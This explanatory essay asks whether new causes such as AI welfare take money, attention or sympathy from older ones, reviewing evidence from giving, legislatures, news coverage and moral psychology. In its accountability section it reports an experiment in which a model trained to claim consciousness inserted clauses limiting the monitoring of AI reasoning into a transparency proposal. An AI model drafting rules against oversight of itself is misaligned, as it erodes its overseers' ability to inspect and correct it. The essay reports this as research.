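# Do New Causes Displace Old Ones? Evidence from Giving, Legislatures, News and Moral Psychology

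## What it means for one cause to displace another

When a new moral cause attracts supporters, people often object that it will take money, attention or sympathy from older causes. They have recently raised this objection to AI welfare, which means both the interests that AI systems may have for their own sake and the work of studying or protecting those interests. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, call the debate over whether AI systems are conscious "a useless distraction" and expect rights for AI to weaken human rights. People have made the same objection to earlier causes and to big charity campaigns. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, mention a "heated concern" that such campaigns succeed at the expense of other charities.

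AI welfare work so far includes interviewing AI models about their preferences and setting rules for how people may treat them. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic added a rule against abusing its Claude models. The rule covers only "sustained and needless" cruelty, according to Shanklin (2026) in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman (2026) disapprovingly describes a "retirement interview" that Anthropic held with an older model, Claude Opus 3.

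Displacement, or crowding out, is a loss to an older cause that would not have happened without the new one. This definition compares the actual year with one nobody can observe, in which the donors and the economy are the same but the new cause doesn't exist. Suppose a homeless shelter's income falls by 10 percent in the year that an AI welfare fund opens. The fund displaced that money only if the shelter would otherwise have kept it. If the shelter's largest donor died that year, the fund may have had nothing to do with the loss. A shelter whose income grew by 5 percent has also suffered displacement if its income would have grown by 8 percent without the fund.

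### Lift, shift and early gifts

Economists call the money a new cause adds to total giving "lift" and the money it takes from other causes "shift". Time-shifting, by contrast, happens when donors give earlier or later than they otherwise would, with no change in the total over the whole period.

Suppose a new charity runs a launch campaign in January and receives $100,000. Without the campaign, donors would have spent or saved $60,000 of this, which is the lift. They would have given another $25,000 to other charities, which is the shift. The last $15,000 comes from a donor who had planned to support the new charity in December and gave early.

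The substitution rate is the amount other causes lose for each unit the new cause gains. It comes out differently depending on whether the early gift counts as a gain:

| | January only | Whole year |
|---|---|---|
| New charity's gain from the campaign | 100 | 85 |
| Other charities' loss | 25 | 25 |
| Rise in total giving | 75 | 60 |
| Substitution rate | 0.25 | 0.29 |

With the early gift included, the rate is 25 divided by 100, or 0.25. Without it, the rate is 25 divided by 85, or about 0.29, because the charity would have received the other 15 by the end of the year anyway. The January figures therefore overstate the new money and understate how much other charities lost for each unit gained. The January accounts would look the same if the early donor had planned to give the 15 to a different charity in December, but the 15 would then count as shifted money, so other charities would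 lose 40 out of 100 and the rate would be 0.40.

Real donors do change the timing of their gifts. Scharf and colleagues had daily records of gifts from more than 100,000 British donors to some 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. They studied six appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella body for thirteen large international charities. In the first five weeks after an appeal, gifts to charities outside the committee rose by 10 percent. They then fell below their normal level, and the net change over twenty weeks was essentially zero. If the researchers had counted only the first five weeks, disaster appeals would have seemed to make people more generous to all charities, whereas in the next five weeks alone they would have seemed to displace other giving.

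### Why shares mislead

Much of the evidence on public attention comes as percentages, and a cause's percentage can fall even when it gets as much attention as before. For example, a legislature might hold 100 committee hearings in one year, 20 of them on housing, and the next year hold the same 100 plus ten on a new issue. Housing would still have 20 hearings, but its share would drop from 20 percent to 18.2 percent because the total rose to 110.

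A new issue that gets any hearings always lowers the combined share of the others, even if they lose no hearings, because shares add up to 100 percent. The share alone therefore can't be used to tell this harmless case from a harmful one. If the legislature had room for only 100 hearings and made space for the new issue partly by cancelling two on housing, housing would have 18 out of 100, or 18 percent. That is almost the same percentage as in the earlier example, but here housing has lost two hearings.

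A falling share is not evidence of displacement without the underlying amounts, so researchers need to count the hearings, dollars or minutes of airtime and look at the total as well. Shares still give some indication of relative prominence, which may matter to a campaigner who wants an issue at the top of the list.

### Estimating what would have happened

Amounts can also mislead if they are only compared over time. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, use American tax returns, in which deductions for charitable gifts came to $173 billion in 2009 and $226 billion in 2017, both in 2017 dollars. Giving was low from 2008 to 2013, during and after the Great Recession. Older charities would therefore have appeared to lose money to a cause that took off in 2008 and to gain from one that took off in 2014, whatever its actual effect on them.

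The timing of the two changes can also make it unclear which caused the other. Supporters may tire of an old cause before they look for a new one. The old cause then shrinks as the new one grows, as it would if the new one had displaced it, but it would have shrunk anyway.

A randomized experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who encounters the new cause. Researchers might show an appeal in a randomly chosen half of a country's postal districts, then count gifts to all charities in both halves. A recession or a cold winter would affect both halves about equally, so if older charities receive less where the appeal ran, by more than chance would explain, the appeal is responsible. In *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, Adena and Hager (2025) used a nationwide experiment to study fundraising on Facebook.

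Experiments have their own weakness because researchers can randomize an advertisement far more easily than a social movement. Their results also depend on the setting. Deryugina and Marx note that in many laboratory experiments, an incentive or opportunity to give to one charity reduces gifts to the others, while studies of donors outside the laboratory have mixed results. This is not very surprising, since a participant with a few dollars from the experimenter and two charities to choose from has fewer places to find extra money than a donor with a bank account.

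When researchers can't run an experiment, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, an event outside people's control that separates affected from unaffected groups almost as a random draw would. Deryugina and Marx used tornadoes, which create a sudden need for help and aren't caused by local generosity. Between 2002 and 2017, 327 tornadoes in the United States each killed at least one person. They looked at giving by people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, because people closer by may have lost income, or may have given blankets and labor that don't appear on a tax return.

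Simply comparing giving in places that had tornadoes with giving in places that did not would mix up the effect of tornadoes with the effect of lower income. In 2002, average income was about $40,000 in areas that had a deadly tornado elsewhere in their state at some point in the period, and about $52,000 in areas that had none.

Deryugina and Marx therefore compared changes in giving. Suppose gifts to older charities fall from 50 to 46 in towns where a new campaign ran, and from 50 to 47 in towns where it did not. The campaign accounts for a fall of 1, because the other 3 happened everywhere. This assumes that gifts would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns without the campaign, which nobody can observe. Deryugina and Marx worried, for example, that severe tornadoes might have become more common in states whose economies were growing faster, so they allowed for local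 trends and changes in income.

Comparisons like these also need an unaffected place to compare with. Researchers can choose from thousands of postal areas, but a country has only one national legislature, so when a new issue reaches it, the country has no unaffected one to compare it with.

### How large, and how sure

Deryugina and Marx estimate that each tornado death raises total giving in the surrounding state by $2.21 million, with a standard error of $1.09 million. The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically be from the true value by chance. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly $70,000 to $4.35 million. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval the same way, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true value.

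The lower end of this interval is just above zero. The data therefore favor some rise in total giving and count against perfect substitution, in which every dollar for tornado victims would be a dollar less for someone else. They provide very little information about the size of the rise. Partial displacement also remains possible, because total giving can rise while some charities receive less. In the example of the new charity, giving rose by 60 over the year even though other charities lost 25.

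An interval that includes zero does not by itself rule out displacement. Suppose a study finds no average change in older charities' income, with an interval from a 10 percent loss to a 10 percent gain. The study has not detected displacement, but it has not ruled out an average loss of 8 percent.

Sympathy and worry have no natural unit like the dollar, so psychologists usually report a standardized effect size, written *d* or *g* (*g* includes a slight correction for small samples). They divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Suppose people rate their concern for refugees from 0 to 100. Those who have just read about AI welfare average 57, the rest average 60, and the standard deviation is 15. The difference of 3 is a *d* of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a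 random person from the more concerned group would outscore a random person from the other group only about 56 percent of the time.

A small effect can still matter, since a slight change across millions of people can add up. But no formula converts a *d* of 0.2 into dollars or votes, so researchers would have to measure those separately.

### What an older cause can lose

A cause can lose money, volunteer time, official time (the hours that legislators and regulators spend on it), news coverage, the public's worry, or people's sympathy. A committee has a fixed number of sitting days and a front page has limited space, but a donor can support a new charity without giving less to others by eating out less, and a volunteer can give up an evening of television. Whether worry and sympathy have a fixed limit is much less clear, and a good part of the disagreement about new causes is over this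 question.

A cause can lose one of these without losing another. A famine can drop out of the news while its regular donors keep giving by monthly transfer. A legislature can hold fewer hearings on a disease in the same year it raises funding for research into it.

Research on AI ethics shows how far apart the measures can be. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, argue that scholars give too much attention to the possible rights of machines and too little to the harm that biased algorithms do to people. They counted what each field had produced and attracted:

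| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing algorithmic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |

Work on robot rights and moral status makes up 53 percent of the two fields' combined publications, but only 27 percent of their grants and 13 percent of their policy documents. The balance between the fields therefore depends on which output is counted. Karthikeyan and Boudourides rightly say that their figures do not demonstrate displacement. To show that, they would need to estimate how many papers and grants on bias there would have been if nobody had written about robot rights.

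Losing one resource can still lead to losing another. Deryugina and Marx cite earlier work by Philip Brown and Jessica Minty, who found that media coverage and online giving were correlated after the 2004 Asian tsunami. If coverage does bring in donations, a cause that loses airtime may later lose income too. Researchers who have measured only the lost airtime still have to check whether donations also fell.

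## The case that new causes take from old ones

People who hold this view point out that a newscast lasts a fixed number of minutes, a household can give away only so much money, and a person can follow only a few public problems at once. If older causes already take up all the available time, money or attention, a new cause can grow only by taking some from them. Social scientists developed several versions of this argument, based on different limits, decades before the dispute over AI welfare.

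### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs thought that Americans' interest in a domestic problem rises suddenly and then fades, usually with the problem still largely unsolved. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. **Pre-problem stage.** A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than when the public takes an interest later.
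2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alert the public. People are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and sacrifice, partly because many of them benefit from the problem's causes. Cars produce smog, for example, but drivers want to keep them.
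4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored.
5. **Post-problem stage.** The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programs that began during the period of enthusiasm often carry on.

Competition between issues begins at the fourth stage. By then, Downs wrote, some other issue is usually entering the second stage, and it "exerts a more novel and thus more powerful claim upon public attention." The older issue is already losing attention because people are bored or discouraged. The new issue speeds up that decline, and only the extra loss counts as displacement.

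Downs's account is especially worrying for moral causes. He thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people don't suffer from it, if a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements behind it, and if it isn't exciting or no longer is. His examples included poverty and racism. Causes like these need the support of people who aren't directly affected, and those people can easily turn to something else.

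But Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention and effort afterwards than it had before its discovery. The Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the American government's War on Poverty, still existed in 1972 although poverty had faded as a public issue. An older cause can therefore lose public attention and still keep much of what it gained from that attention.

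*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), an early test of Downs's account, found that government organizational activity peaks during the peak in public concern or just after it. If a new issue arrives early enough to cut that concern short, the older cause might never get the agencies that would have lasted after the concern faded.

### Arenas with limited room

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "public arenas" such as the news media and legislatures. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at once. Seriousness alone doesn't determine whether a problem gets in. Drama and novelty help, as does a good fit with the culture and with the routines of the organization that runs the arena. Success in one arena can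 also bring success in others, as when news coverage prompts a hearing that leads to more coverage.

They gave two reasons for expecting the capacity to be limited. Prime space and prime time for presenting problems are scarce, and members of the public have limited time, money and "surplus compassion", meaning the sympathy they have left for causes beyond their immediate concerns. Someone worried about losing a job may have little of it. On this account, concern for AI systems would compete for surplus compassion most directly with other causes that rely on the sympathy of outsiders, such as famine relief.

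Problems also compete on two levels in this theory. Different subjects, such as housing and crime, compete for attention, and within each subject, rival descriptions of what is wrong compete for acceptance. A journalist writing about the ethics of AI companies, for example, could cover how they treat their models or how they treat the people who label the training data. An argument over AI welfare could therefore take attention from other problems in AI ethics without affecting famine relief.

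Hilgartner and Bosk expected the rise of one problem to "be accompanied by the decline of one or more others". Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned this idea into equations in order to study short-lived online trends. They give each issue a share of attention, and the shares always add up to one. An issue's next share depends on its current share, its latest change and a random influence:

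potential share = current share + α × (current share − previous share) + random change

The number α sets how much of an advantage rising issues get in the arena. The model sets any negative potential share to zero, then divides every potential share by the total so that the shares add up to one again.

Suppose α is 1, and a random influence adds 25 points to a new issue and nothing to the others. In percentages:

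| | Last week | This week | Potential share | Next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Crime | 40 | 30 | 20 | 16 |
| New issue | 10 | 20 | 55 | 44 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 125 | 100 |

Housing loses ten points although nothing about housing has changed. The whole loss comes from the last step, dividing by the total, which assumes fixed capacity. The equations therefore show what would happen if attention were fixed, but not whether it is. Castaldo and colleagues call theirs a "toy model" and did not intend it to fit real data.

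They defend the assumption by arguing that the audience is limited even if the space isn't. A website can publish any number of stories, but its readers have no more hours in the day than newspaper readers had. This is plausible for time as a whole, but people can still read more about politics by watching fewer films.

### Zhu's zero-sum theory

The communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu took the argument furthest. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, described the public agenda as a zero-sum game, in which any issue that joins does so at the cost of others. He divided the public agenda into five parts and argued that each has a limit:

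- **Interest groups** had multiplied for two decades, but new groups were now competing with established ones for the same supporters.
- **The media** had about 22 minutes in a network newscast, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and room for seven or eight stories on the front page of the *New York Times*.
- **The audience** had limited leisure and, more importantly, limited mental capacity to take in information.
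- **Individual policymakers** had the same mental limits as everyone else, and often preferred to handle one problem at a time.
- **Government policy** had to divide a budget.

Zhu thought the most fundamental limit was the number of issues the audience could follow. Cable channels had added hours of news, but he saw little evidence that the media covered more issues, and he doubted that the public could follow more. In surveys that let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

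His mathematical model treats concern as something that issues win from one another. News about the Gulf War "recruits" people who were concerned about something else, while news about other issues causes "defection" among people concerned about the war:

change in concern about the war = *b* × (war news × concern about other issues) − *c* × (other news × concern about the war)

The numbers *b* and *c* measure how strong the two effects are. Because the model multiplies news by concern, the same amount of war news draws in twice as many people when 40 percent of the public is concerned about other issues as when 20 percent is.

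Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on the evening news of three television networks. To measure concern, he used 16 national polls that asked for the most important problem facing the country. If the theory was right, news about each issue should have drawn people away from each of the other two:

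| News about | Effect on concern about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | Fell, as predicted |
| War | Deficit | Fell, as predicted |
| Deficit | Recession | Rose, against the prediction |
| War | Recession | Rose, against the prediction |
| Recession | Deficit | No statistically significant effect |
| Recession | War | No statistically significant effect |

The deficit and the war each took public concern from the other. War news drew concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again as the allied forces built up. Deficit news drew concern from the war around the government shutdown in October. But news about either one made people more concerned about the recession. Zhu's explanation is that reporters often speculated about how the deficit or the war would hurt the economy.

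Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six results fit the theory. Two of those four, the results for recession news, pointed in the predicted direction but could easily have arisen by chance. Zhu had written that all six effects should be statistically significant, and only two were.

The data also have weaknesses. Zhu had only 16 polls for 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. The three issues made up only 40 percent of the public's answers, and he had to assume that they competed only with one another. Asking people for the single most important problem also makes issues compete, since a person who switches from "the deficit" to "the war" may be just as concerned about the deficit as before.

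In a later study, *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park examined four months of Korean tweets, blogs and online news after the Sewol ferry disaster of 2014 and found that attention to some issues displaced attention to others. But thirty years after his original article, Zhu no longer treated competition as the established rule. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) call it "an unsettled question" whether the public agenda is mainly competitive or cooperative.

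### Budgets for giving

The economic argument starts from what the economist Richard Thaler called "mental accounting", the habit of dividing money into separate budgets, such as rent, holidays and gifts, and being reluctant to move it between them. Suppose a household sets aside $1,000 a year for charity and gives $200 of it to a new AI welfare fund. Its other charities lose $200, a substitution rate of 1, even if the household could easily have afforded to give another $200.

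How much a new cause takes from old ones depends largely on which budget the donor uses. A software engineer might count a $200 gift to a new cause as spending on a professional interest, like a conference ticket, and leave the charity budget unchanged. Mental accounting therefore predicts full displacement only when donors treat the new cause as another charity.

National figures make American giving look like a budget fixed as a share of the economy. Giving USA (2026), in *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, estimates that individuals, bequests, foundations and corporations gave American charities 5.7 percent more than in 2024. The total is about 2 percent of US gross domestic product, which was a little under $31 trillion. The ratio has stayed near 2 percent for decades, through the growth of environmentalism, the AIDS crisis and the arrival of online fundraising. If new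 causes mostly brought in new money, we might expect the ratio to have risen.

This is the best simple evidence for a fixed budget, but the ratio of giving to GDP is too coarse to detect most new causes. A tenth of a percentage point of GDP is about $31 billion, while all American giving to the environment and animals came to $24.57 billion in 2025. Even if donors had added that entire sum to their other giving, the ratio would still have been "about 2 percent".

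Even at a constant ratio, giving grows with the economy. Total giving rose by about $33 billion in 2025, so a new cause could have received hundreds of millions of dollars without any older cause receiving less than the year before. Displacement would then mean slower growth for older causes. Giving to human services, for example, rose by 5.3 percent but might have risen by more without new causes.

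Susan Rose-Ackerman, an economist and legal scholar, explained in 1982 how competition for donors could leave charities worse off as a group. In her model, charities reach donors through fundraising appeals, and new charities can enter freely. An appeal benefits a charity whenever it raises more than it costs, even if most of the money comes from other charities' supporters. Charities can therefore keep entering and sending appeals after this stops helping the sector as a whole.

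Suppose a new charity spends $40,000 on letters and receives $100,000, of which $90,000 would otherwise have gone to other charities. The new charity is $60,000 better off. But total giving rose by only $10,000, so after paying for the letters, charities as a group have $30,000 less to spend on their work. The older charities may then spend still more on letters to win their donors back.

The size of the harm depends on how much of the money would otherwise have gone to other charities. If that were true of only $20,000 of the $100,000, total giving would have risen by $80,000, and the sector would have been $40,000 better off after paying for the letters. Rose-Ackerman's argument explains why charities might keep fundraising even when it mostly moves money between them, but only data on donors can show how much money moves this way.

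### A finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that worry is limited too. According to her theory of a finite pool of worry, people who become more worried about one risk become less worried about others, even if those risks are as great as before. Worry moves people to act, so if a recession makes them worry less about climate change, they may stop pressing for measures against it even though the climate is still warming.

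The finite pool of attention is a related but weaker hypothesis. A person may stop reading about climate change during a pandemic and still be just as worried when somebody mentions it. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026) cites research on the COVID-19 pandemic that found much stronger evidence for a limit on attention than on worry.

Weber's theory concerns threats, and many moral causes do not threaten the people who support them. Someone can give to a refugee charity in another country without being afraid. Applying the theory to AI welfare therefore requires also assuming that sympathy runs out the way worry is supposed to. Hilgartner and Bosk's "surplus compassion" is closer to what the critics of AI welfare have in mind.

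### What critics say AI welfare takes away

Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies the people who label data and filter toxic content for AI companies, makes the angriest version of the complaint. *The Rank Hypocrisy of "AI Welfare"* (Casilli, 2025) responds to a *Wired* article about whether AI systems should have the right to strike. He calls model welfare a "red herring" that moves the focus from exploited workers to "a fake philosophy", and compares it to Nike asking people to overlook sweatshop workers and think about the rights of sneakers. In his view, millions of data workers lose public attention and the chance to hold companies responsible for how they are treated.

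Casilli draws on his work with hundreds of AI workers and organizers in Africa and Latin America, and on ties between AI companies and the researchers who promote AI welfare. He says that lawyers and police harassed his team in Kenya to stop them from speaking to union leaders. The fieldwork is good evidence that companies treat data workers badly, but it doesn't show that interest in AI welfare made their treatment worse. Casilli himself says that the companies had spent years fighting unions before they took up the subject. The industry ties suggest a motive for distracting the public, but he would also need to show that journalists or regulators paid less attention to data workers because of AI welfare.

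Casilli's targets include *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, in which Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to acknowledge that AI welfare is an important issue, develop ways of assessing it, and prepare policies for treating AI systems with appropriate concern. They call these steps "low-cost" and compatible with work on AI safety. If they are right, the steps would take little money from anything else. That doesn't answer Casilli, whose complaint is mainly about public attention, because a company can attract a lot of press with a very cheap program.

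The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the design of digital products, is more cautious. Its article *Can AI Suffer?* accepts that a debate about AI sentience is inevitable, but calls it a distraction "if it pulls our attention away" from product design, liability and human welfare. The people who would lose attention are workers facing automation and users who turn to chatbots for companionship or therapy. The article contains no evidence that attention to them has fallen. Its main evidence concerns Anthropic's Claude, whose more human-like behavior it attributes mainly to changes in the written instructions the company gives the model. This is a reason to doubt that the behavior reveals feelings, but it has no bearing on whether the debate displaces other concerns.

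Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, worries that people will mistake lifelike AI systems for conscious beings. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering (2026), he calls efforts like Anthropic's "premature" and "dangerous" and argues that they could distort moral priorities. People would then lose their rightful place in others' moral concern, though this is a prediction, not a report of a loss that has already happened. The argument depends more on people being mistaken about AI than on sympathy being scarce, since the harm comes from giving sympathy to things that can't benefit from it. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, that part of the argument would fail, even if sympathy were strictly limited.

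Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on researchers' time and money in *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, a paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They take no position on whether AI systems could have inner states. Their title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of indifference to the truth. They argue that developers can train a model to express more or less distress, and that no later event would reveal that a welfare measure was wrong. By contrast, when Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detector that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, a lawsuit forced changes.

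Xiao and colleagues therefore want researchers to move "from AI welfare to human welfare in AI interaction". They say that resources now spent on speculation about machine experience would be better spent on studying how AI affects people, and they recommend that funding agencies not make AI welfare a separate priority. In their view, AI welfare would take resources from fields with measurable effects on people, such as fairness, privacy and safety. They list several programs as evidence of investment in AI welfare, including a fellowship at Anthropic and the Digital Sentience Fund, but they don't estimate how much fairness or privacy research lost. A donor to the Digital Sentience Fund might have no interest in fairness research and, if the fund closed, might give the money to animal charities or keep it.

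*Against AI Welfare* (Dorsch, Coeckelbergh and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to the rest of nature. It proposes a "Precarity Guideline" that bases entitlement to care on features researchers can observe, rather than on a potential for suffering. It also cites humanitarian crises, biodiversity loss and climate change as reasons to put living beings ahead of machine learning algorithms. In this argument care is scarce, and people, animals and ecosystems might go without it. But the severity of these crises is a reason to spend more on them whether or not AI welfare takes anything away. *The Collective Risk Structure of AI Welfare*, a separate paper by Dorsch, also uses the phrase "red herring", but means that the focus on consciousness obscures other grounds for moral status. That is a complaint that philosophers are asking the wrong question, and data workers might not benefit if they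 asked a better one.

The claim that people matter more is easily confused with the claim that people are losing out. *Against "Model Welfare" in 2025* (2025), a forum post, begins with two stories that appeared next to each other in the writer's news feed, one about parents suing OpenAI over their son's suicide and the other about model welfare. The writer concludes that human welfare should come first. Because both stories appeared in the feed, the example shows a contrast in importance but no sign that one story displaced the other.

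### Losing accountability

Some critics fear a loss that doesn't depend on scarcity. Xiao and colleagues describe two ways companies could use AI welfare to avoid responsibility. A company could describe a fault in its model, such as making things up, as the model's own preference. It could also refuse an outside audit on the grounds that testing would distress the model. They call these "structural possibilities, not descriptions of current practice".

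They support this with an analogy and an experiment. The analogy is to laws considered in some American states that would have required people who filmed cruelty on farms to report it quickly. Supporters said this would help the animals, while critics said it would stop investigators from gathering enough evidence to prove a pattern of abuse. In the experiment, researchers asked a model trained to claim it was conscious to edit a proposal on AI transparency, and it added clauses limiting the monitoring of AI systems' reasoning. This shows that such a model may write rules against oversight, but it is not evidence that a company or a regulator would adopt them.

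Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern on October 30, 2026, when he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. His concern is about who answers for what an AI system does, so it would apply even if public attention were unlimited. Even if every newspaper in the country covered an injured user's case, the user could still lose in court because the law held the AI system responsible rather than its maker. Counts of news stories or donations would not measure this kind of harm, so researchers would have to look for it in court rulings, refused audits and the terms on which companies accept liability.

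## The case that causes grow together, and the case that it depends

Most people could give more money, time or sympathy than they do now. According to the complement view, a new cause that prompts them to do so can grow without taking anything from older causes, and the habits and organizations it builds may even help those causes. Economists call two goods complements when buying more of one leads people to buy more of the other, as with printers and ink, and substitutes when it leads them to buy less, as with butter and margarine. The conditional view holds that causes can be either, depending on the setting.

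### Needs and requests

People can't give money to solve a problem they have never heard of. Bekkers and Wiepking (2011), in *A literature review of empirical studies of philanthropy*, identified eight mechanisms that lead people to give, including awareness of need and solicitation (being asked to give). Campaigners for a new cause tell people about needs they didn't know of and ask them for help, so the cause may bring in money that donors would otherwise have spent on themselves.

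Awareness and requests can help causes grow together, but they can also work against older causes. A household that might answer a single charity letter may throw them all away when ten arrive in a week.

### Warm glow

Early economic models assumed that donors are "pure altruists", who care only about what a charity achieves and not about who pays for it. Suppose a woman with $100 gives $28 to a shelter that receives $20 from other people. The government then taxes her $10 and gives it to the shelter. A pure altruist would cut her gift by $10, because the shelter would still have $48 and she would still have $72 for herself.

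Real donors cut their gifts by much less than this when governments contribute. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, explained why with warm glow, the satisfaction people get from their own giving. If the woman gave 28 percent of her income purely for this satisfaction, she would give $25.20 of her remaining $90, and the shelter would end up with $55.20. Economists call the cut in her gift crowding out too, but this example involves only one cause.

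Warm glow can lead donors to replace one cause with another or to keep giving to both. If each gift brings its own satisfaction, giving to an AI welfare fund leaves the pleasure of giving to the shelter intact. But some donors may mainly want to feel that they have done their share, and either gift can give them that feeling. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* reports evidence of this second pattern from a laboratory experiment. Information about the importance of charitable giving raised gifts to charities and lowered gifts to politics, while information about political campaigns did the reverse.

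The economist David Reinstein puts the two possibilities into one equation. In Reinstein's review *Are charities in competition?*, a simple model of a donor's preferences leads to:

gift to the old cause = *A* + *B* × gift to the new cause

Here *A* is what the donor would give the old cause if she gave the new one nothing. The number *B* depends on how far one gift satisfies the wish to make the other. Suppose *A* is $500 and the donor gives $200 to a new cause:

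| Value of *B* | Gift to the old cause | Effect on the old cause |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $400 | Loses 50 cents for each dollar the new cause gains |
| 0 | $500 | None |
| 0.1 | $520 | Gains 10 cents for each dollar the new cause gains |

Economic theory alone doesn't determine whether *B* is positive or negative. The sign could differ between donors, and between pairs of causes for the same donor.

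Warm glow may also be a weaker motive than its popularity among economists suggests. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, paired each participant in an experiment with a child whose home had been in a serious fire. Participants could pay for books for that child through the American Red Cross, while the researchers controlled how much outside funding went to the child's books. When the researchers moved a dollar from the participant's budget to the books, participants cut their gifts by 97 cents if the outside funding was low and by 82 cents if it was high. On average, warm glow had less than one-twentieth the weight of altruism in participants' choices, and only 9 percent of them gave for warm glow alone.

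So most of these participants wanted a particular child to have books, not only the good feeling of giving, which another charity could also have provided. A gift to an AI welfare fund would have left the child without books. A donor with this motive who gives elsewhere still has the same reason to help the child, but less money to do it with. It is uncertain whether the result extends to ordinary donations, since few charities match a donor with one identified child who depends on the gift.

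### After a first good act

A person who gives once may start to think of herself as someone who gives, and so may give again when the next charity asks. Psychologists call this moral consistency. Its opposite is moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel free to do less afterwards.

Whether giving to one charity reduces or increases giving to others may depend on the donor's history. Reinstein quotes a suggestion by Jason Schukraft that someone who donates a fixed percentage of income every year will probably give less to one charity after giving to another, but that for someone who has rarely donated, a first charity could be "the gateway to more regular donations". AI welfare might therefore help older causes if it attracts young engineers who have never donated, and cost them money if it mainly attracts experienced donors.

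The evidence so far does not clearly favor consistency. In a field experiment, Reinstein and colleagues asked some people for gifts more than once and varied the delay between requests. They found some crowding out, but mixed evidence on whether a longer delay changed it. A longer delay could weaken both the feeling of having earned a rest from giving and the sense of being a donor, so the two effects might partly cancel out.

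### What movements pass to one another

Causes can also share people and methods. In *Social Movement Spillover*, Meyer and Whittier (1994) studied how the women's movement influenced the American peace movement of the 1980s. They argued that movements give rise to other movements, form coalitions, and change the culture and politics in which later campaigners work. A campaigner who learned to run meetings or organize a march in one movement can use the same skills in the next.

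Shared members can also hurt the older cause. If an experienced animal welfare lobbyist moves to an AI welfare group, the animal group loses a skilled worker unless she works for both or it finds someone equally good.

Minkoff (1997), in *The sequencing of social movements*, tested spillover using yearly data on the American civil rights and feminist movements from 1955 to 1985. Each additional Black organization was associated with almost 3 percent more feminist protests and 2 percent more new women's organizations two years later. Minkoff attributes this to established organizations supplying activists, money and information, and making funders and officials more willing to deal with similar groups.

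The effect of the newer movement on the older one matters more for displacement. Minkoff found no link between the number of feminist protests or organizations and the number of Black protests once she allowed for other changes, such as public opinion and the number of Black members of Congress. Without those adjustments, Black protests were fewer when feminist protests and organizations were more numerous, with a correlation of −0.60 in each case (−1 is the strongest possible negative correlation). She attributed the decline in Black protest to the movement's own success and to competition among civil rights groups.

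This is some of the best evidence for the complement view, but 31 years of data can't rule out a substantial fall in Black protests. Minkoff's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 percent fewer protests to about 0.8 percent more for each additional women's organization. A 0.4 percent fall per organization would add up to roughly 40 percent across 140 organizations.

The choice of movements may also make spillover look more common than it is. Ring-Ramirez and Earl write in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas* that nearly all methods for studying it involve choosing movements that researchers already expect to influence one another. Feminism and civil rights had common opponents, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covered both. Concern for AI systems and concern for the workers who label their training data have less in common politically, and some supporters of the workers are openly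 hostile to AI welfare.

### The earlier dispute over AI and extinction

The closest precedent for the dispute over AI welfare concerns another new cause, preventing human extinction from AI. In 2023, many researchers and executives warned of this risk, and critics answered that the warnings distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Some people worried about extinction replied that concerns about AI usually reinforce one another. Patients who learn that a hospital has an infection problem don't usually worry less about its waiting lists. Similarly, someone who hears that AI might escape human control has no obvious reason to stop worrying about biased hiring software. Many remedies address both concerns, including better ways to inspect how AI models reach decisions. But a funder with a fixed sum still has to choose, and a politician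 who hears five warnings can rebut the weakest and ignore the others.

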